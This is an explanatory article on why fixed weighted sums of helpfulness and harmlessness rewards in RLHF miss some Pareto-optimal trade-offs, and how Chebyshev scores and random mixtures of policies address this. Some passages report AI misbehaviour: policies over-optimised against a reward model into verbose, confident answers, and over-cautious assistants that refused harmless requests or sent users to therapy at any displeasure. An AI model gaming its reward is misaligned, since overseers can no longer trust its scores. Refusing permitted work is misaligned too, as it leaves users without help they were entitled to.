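# Which safety trade-offs linear reward weighting can never reach

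## Helpfulness, harmlessness and the reward that adds them up

An AI assistant should help people with what they ask without helping them do harm. These aims conflict on some requests, so the developer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. A common method is to score each answer for helpfulness and for harmlessness, multiply each score by a fixed weight, and train the model to earn a high total. Raising the weight on harmlessness should make the assistant more cautious and less obliging. But operations research, the mathematical study of choosing among alternatives under limits, shows that when the set of available trade-offs has a certain shape, some of the best compromises cannot be reached with any choice of weights.

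### How a learned reward trains a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on which later versions build. The researchers, at OpenAI, started from GPT-3, a model that had learned only to predict text. Forty contracted labellers wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The labellers then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a labeller would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter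 model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

RLHF is now one component of "post-training", alongside imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version November 2026). It is still the stage in which developers teach preferences that no program can check, and harmlessness is mostly a preference of this kind.

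A *policy* is the rule by which a model answers. For each prompt x it gives every possible response y a probability, π(y | x), and training changes these probabilities. The reward model gives each response a number, r(x, y). Researchers usually fit the numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

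P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A reward model trained only on comparisons therefore has no natural zero, which makes it awkward to set a minimum score.

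The reward model is also only a stand-in for human judgement, and hard optimisation against it produces answers that score well and read badly. Lambert gives verbose, confident-sounding responses and repeated rare tokens as examples. The usual safeguard is a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from a reference policy π₀, which is typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. The developer then maximises

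E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

Here E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and β scales the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two policies give identical probabilities. Its importance varies between projects. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a coefficient of 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

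### Why there are two scores

Ouyang and colleagues wanted their model to be helpful, meaning that it helps users solve their task, and harmless, meaning that it causes no physical, psychological or social harm, but they trained one reward model on one set of rankings. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, collected two sets of judgements. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the more helpful of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

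A reward model trained on only one of these datasets did far worse than chance on the other, which means it tended to prefer the responses that the other dataset marked as worse. This is probably because refusing to answer is an easy way to look harmless but is sure to be unhelpful, so the same response tends to win in one dataset and lose in the other.

A more practical reason to judge helpfulness and safety separately is that crowdworkers then agree more often. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and safety, and compared this with asking for a single overall preference. Agreement between workers was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, against 61.7% on the overall question. When researchers inspected a sample of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones and fewer than 80% of the combined ones. The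 gain in agreement is modest, but it makes sense. In one of the prompts, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organised answer, while the other declines and mentions the legal risks. A worker who has to choose the better response must first decide how much weight to give safety, and different workers will decide differently.

Some refusals are mistakes that involve no such conflict. Lambert recalls early chat models that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program, even though a full answer would have been harmless. In the hard cases, the detail that makes an answer useful also makes it dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how to wire a pyrotechnic charge to set it off from a distance, which could be for fireworks or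 for a bomb.

Such cases may be a small share of all prompts. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) searched a public safety dataset of about 90,000 prompts, each with two responses, and found 3,552 (roughly 4%) where the two differed in severity of harm and the more helpful response was not the safer one. That figure depends on the prompts in the dataset and the responses paired with each, so it doesn't estimate how often users meet the conflict. But it suggests that a policy's average scores can hide how it handles such prompts, since most prompts don't force a choice.

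The conflict also appears within reward models that have to serve both goals. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. On XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated refusal, the harmlessness-only models picked the right response for 99% of the prompts that called for a refusal but only 6% of those that called for an answer. When at least one single-goal model judged correctly, the models trained on both goals were also right about 62% of the time on safety tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks.

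These were small models, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and size affects how much the two goals conflict. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness in reward-model training from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Part of the apparent conflict in a small reward model therefore comes from limited capacity. A better reward model does not remove the conflict, though, because the policy still has to answer or decline. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found policies that told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. They partly fixed this by training on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts, which means the mix of prompts had been acting as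 a weight.

### Adding the scores

Let h(x, y) be the helpfulness score of a response and s(x, y) its harmlessness score. A policy's two results are the averages

H(π) = E[h(x, y)] and S(π) = E[s(x, y)]

*Linear reward weighting* means choosing a fixed number w between 0 and 1 and training the policy to maximise

w H(π) + (1 − w) S(π)

Adding the scores response by response gives the same result as adding the two averages at the end, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. At w = 1 only helpfulness counts, and at w = 0 only harmlessness. The developer usually also subtracts a KL penalty from the total.

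This is common practice. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, describe standard RLHF as either fitting one reward model to both goals or mixing separate ones by rule of thumb. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) uses as its baseline a 7-billion-parameter model trained directly on the weighted sum, with w varied to trace out the trade-off. Dai and colleagues use an equivalent form. They train a *cost model*, which scores how harmful a response is, and one of their comparison methods rewards the policy with R − νc, where R is helpfulness, c is cost and ν is a fixed number. Substituting s = −c and dividing by 1 + ν gives the formula above with w = 1/(1 + ν). Their seven values of ν, from 0.01 to 100, correspond to weights on helpfulness from 0.99 down to 0.01.

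Some developers multiply the helpfulness and safety scores instead of adding them. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI scored each response on both measures from 0 to 1 and used the product. With weights of 0.5 each, a sum gives 0.5 to both a fully helpful but completely unsafe response and a fully safe but useless one. A product gives both zero. Results about weighted sums therefore do not apply to products without further argument. Yuan and colleagues also counted a refusal as helpful if it explained itself and offered safe alternatives, which removes some of the conflict between helpfulness and safety before the scores are multiplied.

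### Trade-offs as points in a plane

Each policy gives a pair of numbers, which one can plot with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical. The *achievable set* is the set of all such pairs:

{ (H(π), S(π)) : π is an allowed policy }

The "allowed" policies may include every conceivable policy, only those that a particular network can represent, or only those within some distance of the reference policy. The shape of the set depends on which of these the developer means.

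One pair *dominates* another if it is at least as high on both scores and strictly higher on at least one:

H′ ≥ H and S′ ≥ S, with H′ > H or S′ > S

The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. From a point on the front, improving one score means lowering the other. A policy that refuses to explain how to stop a Linux process is not on the front, because correcting that refusal would make it more helpful and no less harmless. Developers can argue about which point on the front to choose, but anyone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to choose a point below it.

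Higher is better for both scores here, so the front is the upper-right edge of the achievable set. Much of the optimisation literature minimises costs or losses instead, which rotates the plot by 180 degrees and puts the front on the lower left. A front that bulges up and to the right here would bulge down and to the left there, so one author may call a curve concave where another calls it convex. Safe RLHF maximises reward while keeping cost low, so readers need to change the sign of the cost before comparing its plots with these.

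A *safety floor* is a minimum harmlessness that the policy must meet:

S(π) ≥ s_min

Chittepu and colleagues state the safety requirement as a ceiling on average cost, E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ, which is equivalent to a floor of s_min on the average safety score if c = −s and τ = −s_min. The reward model has no fixed zero, so a requirement of "at least 6" is meaningless when any constant can be added to every score. Dai and colleagues addressed this by also having workers label each response as safe or harmful, and training the cost model so that zero marks the boundary between the two.

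### Three assistants

The rest of the argument can use a small invented example, with scores on an arbitrary scale.

| Assistant | Behaviour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | refuses often | 2 | 10 |
| B | careful | 5 | 6 |
| C | answers nearly everything | 10 | 2 |

None of the three policies dominates another. B is 3 points more helpful than A but 4 points less harmless, and C is 5 points more helpful than B but 4 points less harmless. C is therefore 8 points more helpful than A and 8 points less harmless. If these are the only policies available, all three are on the Pareto front. An assistant at (4, 5) would not be on the front, because B scores higher on both measures.

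A developer might want B because A seems too timid and C too reckless. Another might have no favourite but insist on at least 6 for harmlessness and want as much helpfulness as that permits. This developer also wants B, because the floor excludes C and B is more helpful than A. Constrained training would maximise helpfulness subject to that floor, but linear reward weighting offers only w to adjust. No value of w makes B's total the highest of the three, as the next section proves, even though B is a good compromise by the definition of the front.

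## Why weighted sums miss nonconvex parts of a front

With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the totals of the three assistants are

A: 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w

B: 5w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − w

C: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

B has a higher total than A only if 6 − w > 10 − 8w, which means w > 4/7 (about 0.57). It has a higher total than C only if 6 − w > 2 + 8w, which means w < 4/9 (about 0.44). No value of w meets both conditions, so B never has the highest total.

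| w | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 2 | A |
| 0.25 | 8 | 5.75 | 4 | A |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | A and C |
| 0.75 | 4 | 5.25 | 8 | C |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | C |

A developer who trains at w = 0.49 gets A. If A seems too cautious and the developer raises w to 0.51, the result is C. Smaller steps do not help, because no weight in between gives B the highest weighted sum. Alfaris makes the same point about weighted sums in general in *Multiobjective Optimization (II)*, a lecture for engineering students at MIT.

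### The last line to touch the set

The reason is geometric, and Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, set out a well-known version of the argument. All pairs with the same total k lie on the straight line

wH + (1 − w)S = k

The slope of this line is −w/(1 − w), which depends only on w, so raising k moves the line up and to the right without turning it. Maximising the weighted sum therefore means raising k as far as possible while the line still touches the achievable set. The policies at which it last touches the set are optimal for that w.

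To see which points such a line can touch last, consider the *convex hull* of the achievable set, the smallest convex set that contains it. The hull consists of all weighted averages of achievable pairs. For two pairs X and Y, these averages fill the straight segment between them. A point P = tX + (1 − t)Y on that segment, with t between 0 and 1, has the total

total(P) = t × total(X) + (1 − t) × total(Y)

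The weighted total of an average of two pairs cannot exceed the larger of their two totals, and the same holds for averages of three or more pairs. The hull therefore has the same maximum total as the achievable set, and every pair that reaches this maximum lies on the hull's edge. A Pareto point in a dent of the front, strictly inside the hull, does not maximize the total for any choice of weights.

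B is in such a dent. The segment from A to C passes through (5.5, 6.5), which is half a point better than B on both scores. The weighted total at that point is half a point higher than B's for any weight, and either A or C has a total at least that high. B's total is therefore always at least half a point below the highest. B is still on the front because no assistant on the list scores (5.5, 6.5), although a mixture of A and C could average those scores.

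Operations researchers call a Pareto point *supported* if it maximises the weighted sum for at least one choice of nonnegative weights, not all zero, and *unsupported* otherwise. A and C are supported, and B is not. If B's harmlessness were 8 instead of 6, B would win for every w between 0.4 and about 0.55. In problems with finitely many options, a supported option often wins over a range of weights like this, according to Cordone's lecture *Paretian preference (2)*. In continuous problems, it more typically wins at a single weight.

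Unsupported points also occur in ordinary planning problems. Cordone gives the example of connecting three sites with two of the three possible links, where each link has two kinds of cost. The three possible networks cost (4, 23), (7, 21) and (9, 18), and none dominates another. But the average of the two outer networks is (6.5, 20.5), which is lower than the middle network on both costs, so no weights select the middle one, though Cordone remarks that it can still be a good compromise. He also notes that the supported share of the Pareto solutions shrinks as the number of criteria grows, which suggests that a developer who also scores honesty or fairness may miss a larger share of the possible trade-offs.

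### On a convex front, every point has a weight

Dents in the front are the only obstacle to reaching a Pareto point with a weighted sum. Let P be any Pareto point on a convex front, and let D be the achievable set together with all the pairs it dominates. D is convex by the definition of a convex front. P lies on the edge of D, because if D extended beyond P in every direction, some achievable pair would beat P on both scores.

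The *supporting hyperplane theorem* guarantees a line through any edge point of a convex set that leaves the whole set on one side. (With three scores the line becomes a plane, and with more a hyperplane.) So there are numbers a and b, not both zero, such that every pair (H, S) in D satisfies

aH + bS ≤ aH_P + bS_P

Neither a nor b can be negative. D contains pairs with P's harmlessness and arbitrarily low helpfulness, so if a were negative, aH would grow without limit as H fell and break the inequality. The same reasoning applies to b. Dividing by a + b gives the weight w = a/(a + b), and at that weight no achievable pair has a higher total than P.

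A convex front is sufficient for every Pareto point to be supported, but it is not necessary. With B at (5, 8), all three assistants are supported, even though three separate points do not form a convex front. A Pareto point is supported exactly when it lies on the outer edge of the hull.

### Points that need a weight of zero

If both weights are positive, the winner is always Pareto-optimal. Cordone proves this by contradiction. A policy that dominated the winner would score at least as high on both measures and higher on one, so its total would be higher. The proof fails if one weight is zero, which the theorem permits (w = 0 or w = 1). Suppose a fourth assistant scored (1, 10). At w = 0 only harmlessness counts, so this assistant would tie with A even though A dominates it.

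A developer could avoid such ties by using only positive weights, but this may exclude some Pareto points. Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, gives a small example. Let one score be x² and the other −x³, where x is any nonnegative number. At x = 0 the scores are (0, 0), which is Pareto-optimal because any increase in x lowers the second score. But moving to x = 0.1 gains 0.01 on the first score and loses only 0.001 on the second, a ratio of 10 to 1. At x = 0.01 the ratio is 100 to 1, and in general it is 1/x, so it has no upper limit as x approaches zero. For any w strictly between 0 and 1, the sum wx² − (1 − w)x³ is highest at

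x = 2w / (3(1 − w))

which is above zero. Only w = 0 selects the point (0, 0).

Geoffrion's response was to define a slightly stricter standard. With two scores, a Pareto point is *properly efficient* if there is some finite number M such that no move to another achievable point gains more than M units on one score for each unit lost on the other. The points that positive weights select all meet this standard. If a policy maximises the weighted sum, a move that gains g units of helpfulness and loses l units of harmlessness cannot raise the total, so

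wg ≤ (1 − w)l, and therefore g/l ≤ (1 − w)/w

The limit for moves in the other direction is w/(1 − w), and M can be the larger of the two limits. Geoffrion also proved the converse, that if the scores are concave and the set of options is convex, every properly efficient point maximises the sum for some positive weights.

The excluded points matter little in practice. Geoffrion showed that, under mild conditions, each is the limit of properly efficient points, so a small positive weight comes close. In the example, w = 0.01 gives x ≈ 0.007. A developer would also seldom want such a point, since it means refusing an improvement in one objective that would barely worsen another. *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem* shows that every Pareto point of a linear problem is properly efficient, so linear problems have no excluded points. Unsupported points like B matter more, because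 B is a reasonable choice and no sequence of weights gets close to it.

### What a weight means

Setting w = 0.7 fixes an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness. One extra point of helpfulness makes up for a loss of w/(1 − w) points of harmlessness, which is about 2.3 points at this weight. It does not mean that helpfulness makes up 70% of what matters. The rate is the same whether the assistant is very safe or already dangerous. Many developers would presumably want more helpfulness in return for a lost point of harmlessness when the assistant is already dangerous, and a fixed weight cannot represent that preference.

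The exchange rate also depends on the units, so a weight means little without the scales of the two scores. If the developer multiplied every harmlessness score by 10, the assistants would behave as before, but A would win up to w = 10/11, or about 0.91, instead of 0.5.

Even with the scales settled, the weight does not say where on the front the result will land, because that depends on the front's shape. Das and Dennis's second finding was that evenly spaced weights need not give evenly spaced points, even when the front is convex. Consider the front

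S = 1 − H^1.2, for H between 0 and 1

This curve bulges outward, so every point on it is supported. Setting the slope of the front equal to the slope of the line gives

H = (w / (1.2(1 − w)))^5

until H reaches its maximum of 1. At w = 0.4 the result is about (0.05, 0.97), and at w = 0.5 it is about (0.40, 0.67). Every weight from 0.55 upward gives (1, 0). A developer who tried the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would get five policies near one end of the front, five at the other end and a single policy in between.

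Alfaris reports a comparison of weighted sums with *normal-boundary intersection*, a method that Das and Dennis published in 1998, on a standard test problem with a convex front. Normal-boundary intersection draws a straight line between the best point for each objective and searches outward from evenly spaced positions along that line. Each method produced 17 solutions, and the variance of the distances between neighbouring solutions was more than a thousand times higher for weighted sums. On nonconvex fronts, normal-boundary intersection can return dominated points, which the user has to filter out.

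A developer can also keep the weighted sum and space the weights differently. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) attribute the unevenness to how fast the best policy moves along the front as w changes. If s(w) is the distance it travels as the weight rises from 0 to w, then s(w)/s(1) is the fraction of the front covered. Choosing weights at equal steps of that fraction, instead of equal steps of w, gives evenly spaced policies. The fraction is usually unknown in advance, so their method alternates between training at the current weights and re-estimating the fraction. In tests that included language-model alignment, the method covered the front more evenly than the methods they compared it with. But their analysis assumes conditions under which every Pareto point is optimal for some weight. B is not optimal for any weight, so respacing the weights would not help to reach it.

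### A score that can reach B

Other ways of combining the scores do select B. The *Chebyshev score* (many authors write "Tchebycheff") starts from an ideal point whose coordinates z_H and z_S are the best attainable values of the two scores taken separately. It then measures a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from that point:

T(π) = max { v(z_H − H(π)), (1 − v)(z_S − S(π)) }

Here v is a weight between 0 and 1, and the developer picks the policy with the lowest T. In the example, C reaches 10 on helpfulness and A reaches 10 on harmlessness, so the ideal point is (10, 10), though no assistant achieves both scores.

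| Assistant | Helpfulness shortfall | Harmlessness shortfall | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With equal weights, B wins because it has the lowest maximum. It also wins at every other v between 1/3 and 8/13, so the result does not depend on the weights being equal. But the sums rank B last, as does the weighted total at w = 0.5.

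The Chebyshev score succeeds because pairs with equal scores form an L instead of a straight line. Every pair with a better score lies above and to the right of the L's corner. No achievable pair lies above and to the right of a Pareto point, so the corner can be placed at any Pareto point, even one in a dent. To select a particular Pareto point, the developer sets the weights in inverse proportion to its shortfalls. B's shortfalls are 5 and 4, so v = 4/9 and both weighted shortfalls are 20/9. No policy has a lower T, because it would have to beat B on both scores, and no achievable policy does.

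In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved the corresponding result for reinforcement learning. Chebyshev scores with positive weights reach every Pareto-optimal policy, but weighted sums can miss some if policies must be deterministic (always taking the same action in the same situation).

The weighted sum and the Chebyshev score are the two ends of one family of scores, as *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) explains. Each score in the family raises the weighted shortfalls to a power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the weighted sum of shortfalls, and as p grows it approaches the largest weighted shortfall, which is the Chebyshev score. B already wins at p = 2, where the score is the straight-line distance to the ideal point, about 6.4 for B and 8 for A and C.

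Multiplying the two scores also favours B, with 30 against 20 for each of the others. Maximising helpfulness while requiring a harmlessness score of at least 6 selects B too. Operations researchers call this the epsilon-constraint method.

A nonlinear score can give different results depending on whether the developer applies it to the average scores or to each response before averaging. A weighted sum gives the same result either way. Suppose an assistant scores (10, 2) on half of its responses and (2, 10) on the other half. Its average scores are (6, 6), so its largest shortfall from 10 is 4. For each individual response, the largest shortfall is 8. The guarantee about Pareto points applies to the quantities put into the formula, so a Chebyshev reward computed for each response does not guarantee access to every point on the front of average scores.

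### What the Chebyshev score costs

The method needs an ideal point, so the developer usually has to find the best attainable value of each score first. A wrong value can change the result. If the developer wrongly believed that a harmlessness of 20 was possible, the largest shortfalls at equal weights would be 10 for A, 14 for B and 18 for C, and the method would choose A. In reinforcement learning the best values are seldom known before training, so *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated city-planning problems, uses an estimate that changes during training.

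The score can also fail to separate a Pareto-optimal policy from one that is only *weakly* optimal, meaning that no other policy beats it on both helpfulness and harmlessness. An assistant at (5, 5) is as helpful as B but less harmless, so B dominates it. But its shortfalls are 5 and 5, and at equal weights it ties with B. Qiu and colleagues prove that if a single policy has the best score, it is Pareto-optimal. A common way to break ties is to add a small multiple of the summed shortfalls, which favours B because its shortfalls sum to 9 and the other assistant's sum to 10.

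For training neural networks, the most serious difficulty is that the maximum is not smooth. Training adjusts a model in the direction that most improves its score, and with a maximum that direction depends only on the objective currently furthest behind. When a different objective becomes the furthest behind, the direction can change abruptly. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) gives the resulting convergence rate as O(1/ε²), so reaching an error ten times smaller can take about a hundred times as many steps.

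Researchers often replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

T_μ(π) = μ log [ exp(v(z_H − H(π))/μ) + exp((1 − v)(z_S − S(π))/μ) ]

The number μ controls the smoothing. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) notes that with m objectives, the approximation stays within μ log m of the exact score. A small μ gives almost the exact maximum, while a large one makes the score rank policies almost as a weighted sum does. In the example, leaving out the equal weights, the smooth scores at μ = 1 are about 5.3 for B and 8.0 for A and C, so B wins. At μ = 20 they are about 18.4 for B and 18.3 for the others, so B loses again, which is the problem the Chebyshev score was meant to solve.

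### How it behaves in training

This makes μ hard to set. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, point out that a fixed value is especially hard to use in reinforcement learning, because the scale of the rewards changes as the policy improves. If μ is too small, only the worst objective has much influence on training. Their method lowers μ during training and raises it again when the objectives pull the model in opposing directions. In tests on a robot that had to search an area quickly while limiting its exposure, they report that the method found policies in nonconvex regions that weighted sums could not reach and that fixed nonlinear scores reached only unstably. In GraphAllocBench, Jiang and colleagues found the smooth Chebyshev score the most robust choice on highly nonconvex fronts. Both results come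 from control and planning tasks, so they do not show how the method performs on language models.

The most direct evidence on language models is less encouraging. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine established ways of combining objectives, including weighted sums and the smooth Chebyshev score, by training models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell from its peak while concision and clarity improved under every method that learned at all, including the Chebyshev score. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, another small model, only the weighted sum had this problem.

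Lu and Jiang's explanation concerns how training proceeds and does not depend on the shape of the front. In a small training step, an objective improves if the responses that score well on it also tend to have a high combined score. If concise answers are easy to produce and often wrong, a combined score that rewards concision can lower accuracy, even when another policy is better on both. B may have the best Chebyshev score, but the training algorithm still has to find it. These experiments did not measure harmlessness, but training might fail in a similar way if refusing is easier for a model than answering carefully.

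The advantage also disappears when there is little to trade off. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used Chebyshev scores to improve agent harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools and instructions. On a secure coding test, the search first found two harnesses that did not dominate each other, but by the last generation one harness was best on both objectives. A front with one or two points has no unsupported points, so a weighted sum could have selected any of these harnesses.

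## Why random choice makes the front of average rewards convex

B was on the Pareto front only because the developer had to choose one of the three assistants. Suppose the developer instead tosses a fair coin for each prompt, and lets A answer on heads and C on tails. Average helpfulness is (2 + 10)/2 = 6, and average harmlessness is (10 + 2)/2 = 6. This policy is a *mixture*, which follows one of several policies at random with fixed probabilities. It is as harmless as B and one point more helpful, so it dominates B. Linear reward weighting still never selects B, but a developer who can use mixtures has no reason to want it. This is the main argument against applying the classical result to language models, which normally sample their responses at random anyway.

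### The score of a mixture

Average helpfulness, written out in full, is

H(π) = E[ Σ_y π(y | x) h(x, y) ]

where the outer average is over prompts x. Each probability π(y | x) is multiplied by a fixed score, so H is linear in the probabilities. A mixture that follows A with probability t, and C otherwise, gives each response the probability tπ_A(y | x) + (1 − t)π_C(y | x). Its scores are therefore

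H = tH(A) + (1 − t)H(C) and S = tS(A) + (1 − t)S(C)

In the example, this is the pair (10 − 8t, 2 + 8t), which moves along the segment from C to A as t rises from 0 to 1. The point (5.5, 6.5) on that segment, previously just a weighted average of A's and C's scores, is now the score of a policy that follows A with probability 9/16. Every mixture with t between 1/2 and 5/8 dominates B. A developer who requires a harmlessness of at least 6 would now choose the even mixture and get a helpfulness of 6 instead of 5.

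The same reasoning applies to any two policies. If the developer allows all mixtures, the achievable set contains the segment between any two achievable pairs, so it is convex. Adding all the dominated pairs keeps it convex, and the supporting-line proof then shows that every Pareto point maximises the weighted sum at some weight. Other policies may tie with it at that weight, so maximising the sum may select one of them instead.

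A coin toss is also a crude way to combine two assistants, because it does not depend on the prompt. A policy that answered like C on innocent requests and like A on dangerous ones would probably beat (6, 6). The front can therefore lie above the segment from A to C, but never below it.

### Conversations and other many-step problems

The formula for H treats a whole response as one choice. In a conversation, or a task an AI agent carries out in stages, earlier choices affect what happens later. Researchers model such problems as *Markov decision processes*. At each step the system is in some state s, and the policy takes action a with probability π(a | s). The action earns a reward on each score, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The *return*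 is the discounted total. A policy is *stationary* if its action probabilities depend only on the current state.

Tossing one coin at the start still averages the returns of two policies, but the result is not a stationary policy, because the system has to remember how the coin landed. Tossing a new coin at every step removes the need for memory but can change the averages. Suppose policy P declines an opening request, which ends the conversation, but would respond cautiously to a follow-up if one arrived. Policy Q answers the request and gives full details if the user follows up. Under either method, half of the conversations reach a follow-up. The user gets full details in all of those conversations with a single toss, but in only half of them with a new toss for each message.

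A stationary policy can reproduce the single-toss result if it weights P and Q in each state by how often they get there. Only Q ever reaches the follow-up, so the combined policy should always act like Q at that point. The general tool for this is the *occupancy measure*, which Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define as

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t)

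This is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If r(s, a) is the reward on one score, the average return on that score is

V = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) r(s, a)

Returns are therefore linear in the occupancy measure, even though they are not generally linear in the action probabilities.

It remains to see which occupancy measures are possible. They are the nonnegative numbers that satisfy one equation for each state s:

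Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. The equation balances the time spent in a state against arrivals there, either at the start or from other states. Any solution comes from a stationary policy, whose probability of taking action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the total for s. Because the equations are linear, the average of two solutions is also a solution. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many equations and inequalities, and no share can exceed 1, so the solutions form a *convex polytope*, a bounded shape with flat sides, such as a polygon or a cube.

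The achievable pairs of returns are a linear image of this polytope, so they form a convex polygon (or, in degenerate cases, a segment or a point). Li, Ju and Shroff show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) that each corner is the pair of returns of a deterministic policy. They also prove that for almost all rewards and transition probabilities, the policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state. A policy only has to randomise in that state to reach the points between two such corners.

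For a language model, we can treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The combined model averages A's and C's next-token predictions, weighting each model by how likely it was to have written the assistant's part of the text so far. After a blunt refusal, for example, nearly all the weight would be on A.

This construction also works if the developer tests helpfulness with ordinary users and harmlessness with hostile ones, because the weights depend only on the text. In general, scores from different environments are harder to handle, since a policy has a separate occupancy measure in each one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers such problems and gives a condition under which stationary policies are enough to reach every Pareto point.

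### How researchers came to disagree

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008) that the usual practice of combining rewards into one number has fundamental limitations, and supported this with three test problems whose Pareto fronts they knew. The best-known test problem associated with Vamplew's work is Deep Sea Treasure, which Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues describe in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (2021). A submarine starts in the top-left corner of a 10-by-11 grid and moves one square at a time until it finds a treasure. Each step takes one point off a time score, and the treasure's value goes toward a second score.

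Researchers have used various sets of treasure values, and at least one makes the front convex. In an invented set that produces a dent, the treasures are worth 1 point after 1 step, 20 points after 10 steps and 100 points after 20 steps. A submarine that always follows the same route has three Pareto-optimal choices, but no weights select the middle one. If it instead heads for the nearest treasure with probability 10/19 and the deepest with probability 9/19, it averages 10 steps, the same as the middle route, and about 48 points instead of 20.

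Vamplew also co-wrote the reply. In *Constructing stochastic mixture policies for episodic multiobjective reinforcement learning tasks*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2009) discussed the advantages of mixtures. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) set out when mixtures are enough in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. They adapt an example with one state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If γ is 0.9, always taking the same action returns (30, 0), (0, 30) or (10, 10). None of these dominates another, but choosing evenly at random between the first two actions returns (15, 15), which beats (10, 10) on both rewards. Alternating between them, starting with the first, returns about (15.8, 14.2), so a policy that never randomises can also beat (10, 10) on both rewards if it may keep track of time.

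Roijers and colleagues' general result concerns a *convex coverage set*, a collection of policies that contains a best policy for every choice of weights. Deterministic stationary policies are enough to build one, and mixtures of its members then match or dominate every other policy. If some policy scored above the surface formed by these mixtures, it would be strictly better than all of them for some choice of weights. That is impossible, because the collection already contains a best policy for those weights. The researchers concluded that developers need the full Pareto set in only one of the settings considered, where developers want several policies to choose from, may have nonlinear preferences and allow only deterministic policies. The researchers did see reasons to insist on deterministic policies in some applications, since tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment, for example,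 may be inappropriate.

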